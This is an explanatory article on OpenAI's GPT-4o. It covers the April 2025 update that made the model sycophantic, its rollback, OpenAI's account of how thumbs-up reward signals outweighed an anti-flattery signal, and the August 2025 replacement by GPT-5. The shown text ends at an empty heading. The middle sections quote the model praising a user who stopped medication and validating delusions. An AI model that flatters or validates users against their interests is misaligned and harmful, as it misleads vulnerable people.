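# GPT-4o: the 2025 sycophancy rollback and the protests over its retirement

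## What was GPT-4o, and what is sycophancy in a chatbot?

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, which the American company OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. It was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for about fifteen months. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers after an outcry from people attached to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Many accounts combine these events into one story, in which customers wanted a flattering chatbot and the company took it away for safety reasons. Whether that story is accurate depends on which version of GPT-4o people were using at each point and on what counts as flattery.

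### One name, several versions

ChatGPT is a service on the web and in phone apps where a person types or speaks and a model replies. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the April episode by four former US government technologists, cites an OpenAI estimate of 500 million weekly users that spring. The service runs several models, and the default model answers unless the user picks another. Paying subscribers could switch models in a menu called the model picker, while free users mostly got whichever model the service assigned. In May 2025, a free account got GPT-4o up to a usage limit and a smaller model after that. A change to the default therefore reached a great many people who had never chosen a model.

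GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from 13 May 2024 until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and it stayed in ChatGPT for 641 days, until 13 February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the users' campaign to keep GPT-4o, calculated these figures from OpenAI's records and found that no model other than ChatGPT's original one was the default for longer. The 641 days include a short period in August 2025 when GPT-4o was missing from the menu.

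Wu's count also leaves out some remnants. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 inside Custom GPTs, assistants that customers set up within ChatGPT for a particular purpose. ChatGPT's voice and image functions, which use a similar base model, continued unchanged because OpenAI treats them as separate models.

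Throughout this time OpenAI kept changing the model and kept the name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published on 2 May 2025, counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give an idea of what these were like:

- In August 2024 OpenAI reported that users tended to prefer the new version, and admitted that it could not tell them exactly how the answers differed.
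- In November 2024 it changed the model's writing style, for paying customers only.
- In January 2025 it gave the model more recent knowledge and also made it freer with emoji.
- In March 2025 it cut the emoji back and described the model as better at catching what people meant without saying it.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the only release notes for the significant March upgrade were one tweet, although the new version had just reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes. OpenAI could also change the model's behaviour without new training by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

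The name "GPT-4o" therefore refers to more than one version of the model. The April update was on general release for about five days. People who pleaded for GPT-4o in August 2025 were asking for a version descended from the one OpenAI had restored at the end of April. That restored version was not free of sycophancy either, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while before the April update. Still, evidence about either the April update or the model people campaigned for does not automatically apply to the other.

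A similar complication affects the API, the interface through which software developers send requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI offers dated versions there, which stay fixed, and it also offered chatgpt-4o-latest, which changed along with the model in ChatGPT. In March 2025 the company said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated version. Wu reports that it had not done so as of August 2026, and that the most recent fixed version still dated from November 2024. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. After that, developers could use only the 2024 versions of GPT-4o, not the one ChatGPT's users had grown used to during 2025.

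Even those versions have end dates. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its public list of models being removed from the API, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the original May 2024 version. A later edition of the list gives 14 January 2027 for the remaining two. OpenAI announced that date only three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months.

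### Sycophancy, warmth and politeness

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Agreeing with someone who is right, or praising good work, is not sycophantic.

An invented example helps distinguish sycophancy from warmth. A woman tells a chatbot that she is about to open a café and asks whether she should resign from her job on Monday. She expects sales of £9,000 a month and costs of £6,500 for rent and ingredients, which leaves £2,500 in profit. She has forgotten wages, and the one employee she needs will cost £3,000 a month.

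A cold and accurate chatbot might write: "Your figures omit wages. With one employee you lose £500 a month. Do not resign on this basis." A warm and accurate one might write: "You've clearly put a lot of thought into this, and it's easy to see why you're excited. I think wages are missing, though, and one employee would turn the profit into a loss of £500 a month. I'd hold off on resigning until we've found a version that works. Shall we look at the prices?" A warm and false one might write: "This is a wonderful plan and the numbers look great. Trust yourself and hand in your notice."

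Both accurate replies mention the £500 loss and differ only in manner. The reply that sends her off to resign is sycophantic because it pleases her by leaving out the fact she most needs. Its friendliness is incidental, since a curt "Yes, the plan is sound" would be just as sycophantic. Politeness is also separate, because any of these replies could be polite.

Sycophancy can also take forms other than praise. OpenAI wrote that the April update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. If the café owner wrongly believed that a friend was stealing from her, a chatbot that agreed with her and made her more suspicious would be sycophantic even if it never complimented her.

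A fairly clean test for sycophancy on questions of fact is to ask the same question twice, with a different opinion attached each time, and see whether the facts in the answer change. Georgetown Law cites research in which models endorsed false mathematical statements after users had primed them to. Sycophancy is harder to test for in matters of taste and judgement. Nobody can look up whether a first novel is ready for publishers, and telling encouragement of its author from flattery is itself a judgement. It is also easier to write a warm and accurate reply by hand than to train a model to produce one. It is quite possible that making a model warmer in practice also makes it more agreeable, and the café example doesn't show whether it does.

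### How training shapes a chatbot's manner

A chat model first learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but has no settled way of answering people. OpenAI gives it one in a further stage called post-training. Developers begin this stage by training the model to imitate a broad set of example answers, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process rates each one and adjusts the model to make higher-rated kinds of response more likely and lower-rated kinds less likely.

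The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. OpenAI uses several together, and in choosing them it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal matters a great deal. Suppose training uses only two signals, correctness and user approval, and adds them up by weight. The accurate reply to the café owner scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, and the flattering reply scores 0.3 and 0.9.

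| Weight on correctness / approval | Accurate reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 40% / 60% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

When correctness has most of the weight, training pushes the model towards the accurate reply. When approval has more weight, training pushes it the other way, even though nobody has changed the correctness signal itself or set out to reward falsehood. These numbers are made up, and OpenAI's account of its training contains no such figures. But OpenAI does explain the April update as a shift in balance, in which new signals weakened an older one that had kept sycophancy in check.

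Approval scores come partly from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that ChatGPT shows with its answers. OpenAI looks at the clicks when it compares a new version with the old one in an A/B test, a trial that gives the new version to a small share of users. It can also turn them into a reward signal, as it did for the April update. A thumbs-down is useful because, in OpenAI's experience, it usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. The café owner might well have given one on the evening ChatGPT told her to resign, months before the losses showed. Georgetown Law distinguishes between whether an answer helps the customer and whether it pleases the customer immediately, and OpenAI concedes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

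OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, which first came out in May 2024. Georgetown Law reproduces the passage, under which the assistant is meant to help users, not flatter them or always agree with them. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. When users ask for criticism of their work, the model should act as a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise".

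OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from default behaviours, which people can change. The defaults include avoiding sycophancy and being warm where the context calls for it, so OpenAI's models are meant to give something close to the warm and accurate reply.

The Model Spec is a target, though. OpenAI says that it usually aims between the present and three months ahead, and that its models do not yet fully follow it. Its rules affect a model only once developers turn them into example answers, reward signals and tests. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, uses the April update to GPT-4o as an example of the gap between those rules and a model's behavior.

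### Dates

The table lists the main events in order. Its entries on the removal and return of GPT-4o in August 2025 are based on OpenAI (2026), the company's announcement of the final retirement, and Nairametrics' news report *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). The news report also includes a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give users ample notice of any future retirement.

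| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI rolls out the flattering update to GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| 27 April 2025 | OpenAI edits the system prompt to limit the effect | OpenAI |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI begins returning users to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours | OpenAI |
| 2 May 2025 | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation | OpenAI |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default model, and GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | Wu |
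| August 2025 | OpenAI restores GPT-4o for paying subscribers | Nairametrics, OpenAI |
| September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may switch models during sensitive conversations, whichever model the user picked | Wu |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI adds guidance to the Model Spec against encouraging emotional reliance on the assistant | OpenAI |
| 18 November 2025 | OpenAI tells developers that chatgpt-4o-latest will leave the API | OpenAI |
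| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI removes chatgpt-4o-latest from the API | OpenAI |
| 3 April 2026 | Access through Custom GPTs ends for business, enterprise and education customers | OpenAI |
| 23 October 2026 | API shutdown date for the original version of May 2024 | OpenAI |
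| 14 January 2027 | API shutdown date for the remaining versions, from August and November 2024 | OpenAI |

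## Why did OpenAI release a flattering GPT-4o in April 2025, and why did it withdraw it?

OpenAI released the April update because a small group of ChatGPT users had liked it and because none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. Some of its testers felt the model's behaviour was off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Over the following weekend, so many people complained about the flattery that the company patched the model and then withdrew it.

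Most of what is known about the release and withdrawal comes from three sources: OpenAI's brief post of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*; its longer explanation of 2 May; and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation published that November by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The three accounts mostly agree, but they differ on how clearly staff had warned about the problem and on which change in training caused it.

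### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day, expecting users to notice fairly little. Its release notes listed stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, better judgement about what to save in memory (the feature that carries details about a user from one conversation to the next), and "subtle changes" to make the model more proactive in conversation. Sam Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), by 26 April he had also admitted that the model still "glazes too much", internet slang for flattering excessively, and promised a fix.

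Users spent the weekend posting screenshots. The best-known example came from a Reddit user who had asked ChatGPT about a business selling literal "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. In the part of the answer reproduced in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), ChatGPT called the idea "genius", singled out a product line named "Personalized Piles" for praise, and said the user would really be selling a feeling. It also suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

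SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT that he was going to stop taking his medication and got an answer beginning "I am so proud of you". VentureBeat reports that the model praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions.

Several of these people were trying to provoke bad replies, and people rarely post screenshots of sensible ones. The examples therefore show how extreme the model's replies could be, but not how common such replies were, and neither of OpenAI's posts gives a rate. With 500 million weekly users, though, even a rare fault affects many people. If one user in 100,000 got a reply like the one about medication, that would be 5,000 people a week.

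After monitoring usage data and feedback since the launch, OpenAI's staff had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", in a post preserved by Willison. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder reported that free users got the older model back overnight and paying customers during Tuesday. Meanwhile, the teams that work on ChatGPT had gathered in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries he had thought, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly."

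### The Sunday-night patch

OpenAI did not publish the system prompt it had changed. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, obtained copies from before and after the patch from a person who specialises in tricking chatbots into revealing their instructions. The earlier prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation and to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI replaced this passage with an instruction to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct, and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

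OpenAI confirmed that the system prompt's line about matching the user's vibe did not cause the flattery, and other observers noticed that the line was much older than the update. For a few days, that line had seemed to be the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, who works at OpenAI, encouraged this view when he announced the fix, writing that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now "found an antidote". Willison believed this explanation at first, but later added a correction that included both points.

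The system prompt patch only covered the problem up. OpenAI could change the prompt overnight, but the flattery came from training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The Decoder reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that a company can't use prompts to remove a tendency that training has put into the weights. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, made much the same point in a Reddit question-and-answer session after the rollback. According to VentureBeat's summary, she said that system prompts can influence tone but are too blunt to make a model reliably good at something as delicate as disagreeing politely. To get rid of the behaviour, OpenAI had to bring back an older set of weights.

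### Two explanations in four days

In its post of 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, so the model had drifted towards supportive but insincere replies. The post did not describe how OpenAI had tested the update or mention any doubts inside the company. Willison called it "relatively thin" and thought its appearance on OpenAI's news page was more notable than its content. He was much happier with the post of 2 May, which he likened to a good report on a service outage. In that post, OpenAI described its training and testing in some detail, admitted that it had overridden some of its testers' misgivings, and called the launch "the wrong call".

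OpenAI's stated objection to the flattery also changed over the week. On Sunday Altman complained that the personality was annoying. On 29 April OpenAI wrote that sycophantic conversations can be uncomfortable, unsettling and distressing, and presented this mainly as a matter of trust in the product. It first raised safety concerns on 2 May, including mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus for the company.

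The rollback was described as a safety correction only afterward. Staff may well have been thinking about safety on the Sunday, especially since a reply about medication was circulating. But the public record from that weekend shows a company embarrassed by its product and customers who, at this stage, wanted less flattery, which was also the safer change.

### How the training went wrong, on OpenAI's account

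OpenAI builds each update from many small changes to the training process. It tests the changes separately, combines them into one model, and then evaluates that model for launch. The candidate changes for April included better use of user feedback and memory, as well as fresher data. According to OpenAI, each had looked beneficial on its own.

The change to user feedback added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had restrained sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the shift larger. It says memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that memory does so generally. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It doesn't explain how fresher data would make a model more flattering or disclose what the primary signal consists of.

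An invented example shows how three harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that, before the update, the primary signal favours a candid reply over a flattering one by 0.30, and that each of three changes brings some real benefit but also shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.12.

| Changes included | Lead of the candid reply | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Candid |
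| Any one | 0.18 | Candid |
| Any two | 0.06 | Candid |
| All three | −0.06 | Flattering |

In this example, the candid reply still wins when a developer tests the changes one at a time or in pairs. With all three, its lead becomes 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06, and training starts to reward flattery. The reversal can't be attributed to any single change, because removing any one of them would restore the candid reply's lead.

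The example also shows how a test for sycophancy would have helped. The first change cuts the lead from 0.30 to 0.18 without changing which reply wins, so someone has to measure the lead to see that two more such changes would eliminate it. OpenAI admits in its post that its release process had no such measurement.

That leaves some room for doubt about OpenAI's account. When OpenAI says that each change looked beneficial individually, it presumably means on the things it was measuring, so a single change could have made the model noticeably more sycophantic without anybody recording it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which teams took the update apart on the Monday and found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In the example, the thumbs signal might have shifted the balance by 0.25, with the other changes contributing very little.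 Retraining the model several times, with one change left out each time, and comparing the results would settle this. OpenAI may have done so, but neither of its posts reports it.

It is unclear how new the thumbs signal was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings this way, because it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But in its post of 29 April, OpenAI described teaching its models with thumbs feedback as if this were normal practice, and in its August 2024 release notes it had mentioned experimenting with methods that used user feedback. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as to choose example answers, and made them a direct reward only in April.

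### What each release check showed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers produced many candidate versions of the update, with slightly different recipes for improving science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. The version OpenAI eventually released, known internally as HH, went through four kinds of check.

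**Offline evaluations** run a model on fixed sets of questions, without live users. They cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. HH did well on them, and OpenAI says the tests of behaviour in particular generally looked good. OpenAI treats these scores as a proxy for how useful a model is, but concedes that the evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. A sycophantic model might pass because, for example, a reply that flatters the user can still get full marks in mathematics if its answer is correct.

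**Safety evaluations** could stop a launch, and HH passed. Most of these tests concern direct harm by a malicious user, although OpenAI also checks answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A model that agrees too readily with a well-meaning user poses a different danger. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception, but it mostly used them to track progress and seldom to delay a release. It reserves its more demanding checks, in which testers deliberately attack the model, for the most advanced models and risky new features. OpenAI doesn't say whether HH went through them, but it probably didn't, because the company considered the update subtle.

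None of these tested for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a model reflects the user's attitude back, but it had not yet made their work part of the release process. This was a strange omission, because the company's published rules already forbade flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had pointed out the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

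Hands-on testing, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", came closest to catching the problem. Experienced staff talk to a new model at length and judge whether it seems helpful, respectful and consistent with the Model Spec. OpenAI said some of these testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

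A member of Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the Times that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this as a problem of sycophancy.

Both versions could be accurate if team members discussed sycophancy among themselves but never recorded it as a formal finding. Even then, "slightly off" seems a mild description of what OpenAI's sycophancy specialists had noticed. But the employees gave their account months later, when having objected to HH had become something to be proud of.

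In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, which of two side-by-side replies users preferred, and usage patterns. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH stood out among the finalists because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

### Why the user trial outweighed the doubts

OpenAI has said that the update did well in evaluations and an A/B test, and that the only evidence against releasing it was the "subjective flags" of its expert testers. The company said it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

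Some staff had misgivings about the model but had trouble naming what bothered them, which put them at a disadvantage against measurements from real customers. A failed safety evaluation could also block a launch automatically, while someone who disliked a model's personality had to persuade the people in charge.

OpenAI had also come to care a great deal about what the A/B test measured. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was controversial because what had counted until then was whether a research demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, when Turley oversaw the update, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important yardstick. An OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure on the grounds that people come back to a product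 they find useful. That is often true, but people also come back to things that flatter them, and a return rate can't distinguish between the two.

The A/B test had a further weakness that OpenAI doesn't mention. It counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to earn them. Such a model should do well on the test whether or not it has become more helpful. The side-by-side comparisons have a similar problem if people chose responses for the same immediate pleasure. OpenAI therefore had less independent evidence for HH than its good results suggested.

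The users who liked HH in the trial may not have been the ones who complained about it a few days later. A slight average preference for HH in an A/B test is compatible with a minority disliking it enough to complain, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the hatred of HH to OpenAI's "most vocal users". Jang acknowledged on Reddit that some users had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-heavy personality, particularly for brainstorming and design, while others found it cringeworthy.

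Another possibility is that the same people changed their minds. Users may enjoy compliments at first and tire of them with repetition, which is roughly what OpenAI meant when it blamed short-term feedback. Experiments on why people rate agreement highly are relevant here, but the April trial can't settle the question because OpenAI has not said how large it was, how long it ran or by what margin HH won. Both explanations are probably partly right. Either way, the complaints don't show that most ChatGPT users wanted the update withdrawn.

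### Was the flattery deliberate?

Some critics thought OpenAI's talk of feedback and signals avoided the real issue. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user argued that the model flattered people because flattery kept them talking, and called this manipulation. *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, by the software engineer Goedecke, borrows a designers' term for features that steer people into acting against their own interests, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Goedecke pointed out that people had been mocking OpenAI's models for sycophancy for months. He had already advised readers who wanted an honest opinion of their work to pretend it was somebody else's.

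The Times investigation partly supports this criticism. It shows that a measure of how often people returned to ChatGPT helped HH win, but not that anyone set out to build a flatterer. The engineers were trying to improve the model's science, coding and intuition, Jang said the sycophancy was unintentional, and the company's own rules prohibited it. But OpenAI chose among several models partly by how much people came back to them, without checking why, and a company can end up with a manipulative product that way without anyone intending one.

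Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, also argued that the episode was much more than a problem of training methods, although it did reflect difficulties with current ones. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, warned that any developer who tunes a model to please people risks the same result. According to VentureBeat, he included Microsoft's Copilot in this warning. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that experts saw no easy fix.

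### The model that came back was sycophantic too

OpenAI restored the version it had released in late March, which staff called GG. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states instead that OpenAI went back to the November 2024 version. The Times account, that OpenAI returned to GG, is more likely to be right because it is based on interviews with employees. OpenAI also wrote in its own notes that it reverted "the most recent update", which would leave the March one in place. The confusion may come from the API, where the newest dated version of GPT-4o was from November.

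Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, also attributed the flattery to a series of updates. GG was among the versions Altman meant, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but OpenAI kept it because it was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's post of 29 April calls the restored model "more balanced", which is fair in comparison with HH.

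GPT-4o had already shown other signs of trouble. In March, Altman and other executives received a surge of puzzling emails from people who had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these messages had alerted the company to the new behaviour. At that time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

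The rollback therefore removed an extreme form of the fault and left a milder one. Two weeks later, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* reported "little evidence that anything was actually fixed". That is too strong if it means that HH and GG were equally bad, but it fits the Times reporting that the older model also flattered people. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was so bad at it, and that a more skilful flatterer would be harder to notice. HH's flattery was obvious when it praised dung on sticks. GG's was milder and less obvious, and the model stayed in service for months.

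### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

In the two posts, OpenAI promised changes to its testing, its communication and users' control over ChatGPT's personality. Some of these changes are easy to check in the release notes, which OpenAI has continued to update, while others concern internal decisions.

| Promise | Public evidence up to August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treat personality and other behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch | Hard to check: the release notes list what OpenAI launched |
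| Test for sycophancy before release | Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI saw an urgent need for such tests and that work on them was under way |
| Offer an opt-in "alpha" test to interested users before some launches | None in the release notes |
| Announce even small updates | Mostly kept |
| List known limitations with each update | Kept for two releases in June 2025, then not in the release notes |
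| Let users choose among several personalities | Kept |
| Gather "democratic" feedback on default behaviour | Partly kept: public input led to changes in the Model Spec in September 2025 |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | Unclear |

OpenAI's promise to block launches over qualitative concerns, even when the A/B test looks good, is the most important because it addresses the decision the company made in April 2025. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped HH. But OpenAI didn't specify who decides or how many testers must have concerns, so much depends on whether managers are willing to disappoint users who like a new model.

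The nearest thing to a public demonstration came in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant only to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. As with GPT-4o, the rollback came after release, but this time OpenAI's own tools found the problem, rather than users on Reddit.

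Testing for sycophancy is an obvious improvement, but a limited one because it guards against a fault that has already happened. A more general approach would be to test for every kind of behaviour the Model Spec prohibits, and OpenAI moved some way towards this when it promised better checks on how well its models follow their own rules. It also conceded that evaluations won't catch everything. That is a good reason to take hands-on testers seriously, because in April they were the only check that could detect a problem nobody had thought to measure.

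OpenAI's communication clearly improved, though gaps remain. Before April 2025 it had claimed that it lacked the research methods to describe subtle changes, and The Decoder quotes its description of model updates as an "artisanal, multi-person effort". In May 2025 it announced a change to GPT-4o's system instructions that only helped the model call its image tool, and in January 2026 it announced a system prompt change that affected a later model's personality. The release notes still describe changes to the system prompt without printing the text, which Willison wanted OpenAI to publish, as Anthropic does. On 4 February 2026 OpenAI also disclosed that it had accidentally reduced one model's thinking time nearly four weeks earlier.

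The lists of known limitations appeared with a voice update and a reasoning model in June 2025. Later notes on new versions describe almost only improvements. OpenAI may record limitations in the longer safety documents that accompany big launches, but small releases like the April update don't get them.

Users did get a choice of personalities, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", by the time of the Times investigation, and by January 2026 they could also adjust warmth and the use of emoji. These settings address the complaint that one default can't suit 500 million people. They do less about sycophancy, because a user who enjoys flattery can choose a friendlier setting, and a friendly model may not remain honest.

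OpenAI was least clear about what it did with the thumbs ratings. On 29 April it wrote that it was revising how it collected and used feedback, to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It did not commit in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal, even though it thought they had probably made the problem worse.

The question came up again in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that he wanted the company to pause side projects such as its video generator for eight weeks. Citing the Journal, Tangermann writes in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. Tangermann took this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement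 even if its models became more sycophantic, but the phrase could just as well describe the long-term measures that OpenAI had promised in April.

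## What happened when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025?

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April remained ChatGPT's default for another three months. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without notice. Subscribers objected so strongly that Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back. By 12 August every paying customer could choose it again, but free users never got it back.

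### The removal

GPT-5 became the default for all logged-in users and turned ChatGPT into "a single auto-switching system", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI has since removed the list of models it was retiring from the notes, but Willison (2025) copied it at the time in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.5, o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and o4-mini-high.

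There was no transition period. Once an account had GPT-5, the old models disappeared from it, and old conversations reopened in whichever GPT-5 model OpenAI considered the closest match. Someone who had spent months writing a novel with GPT-4o, for example, would find GPT-5 replying instead. As Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) points out, people who dislike a new version of a program on their own computer can keep using the old one. ChatGPT users didn't have that option because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers.

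Enterprise customers had a week's warning before they lost the older models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*, and developers kept them in the API. In the same day's release notes, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for Standard Voice Mode, an older way of talking to ChatGPT aloud, but it gave no notice for the model that most people were using.

OpenAI said it removed the older models for simplicity. Altman told reporters before the launch that the old model picker was a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Willison noted that many users had never touched the menu and so had stayed on GPT-4o, missing a year of improvements in other models. Keeping the old models would have meant keeping the menu that GPT-5 was supposed to replace, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI removed them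 on the first day.

Free users were still assigned a model, but it was now GPT-5 up to a usage limit and a smaller version of GPT-5 after that. Subscribers had less choice of models than before. Those on Plus, the cheaper of the main individual plans, could pick only GPT-5 or GPT-5 Thinking, a slower model that reasons at length before answering. Subscribers to Pro, the more expensive individual plan, and Team, the plan for small businesses, also had a more powerful version of GPT-5 Thinking.

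### The router fails on its first day

GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models under one name. Goldman lists a fast main model, a reasoning model, smaller versions of both, and a more powerful reasoning model for the expensive plans. A router, which Altman called the "autoswitcher", sent each message to one of them.

GPT-5's router broke on launch day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman wrote on 8 August that it had been out of action "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He didn't explain how, but hard questions probably went to the fast model when they needed the reasoning one. He also promised to adjust the rule for choosing between the two, which suggests that the router had sometimes chosen badly even while it worked.

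ChatGPT didn't make clear which model had written an answer, so a user who got a bad reply couldn't tell whether the router or the model was at fault. *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, an issue of the technology newsletter Platformer, describes subscribers who felt that ChatGPT was sending all their questions to cheaper models, and Goldman found users who suspected deliberate deception. Neither offers evidence that OpenAI had set the router to save money, but a company does save money whenever its router picks the cheaper model, and subscribers had no way to check.

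The failure makes the first complaints harder to interpret, because some of the people who asked for GPT-4o back on 8 August had been comparing it with a GPT-5 that wasn't working properly. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025) reported on 9 August, after the repair, that users were still split over whether GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that the real problem was that OpenAI had promised a leap and released a model that was "not noticeably better".

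### What people were complaining about

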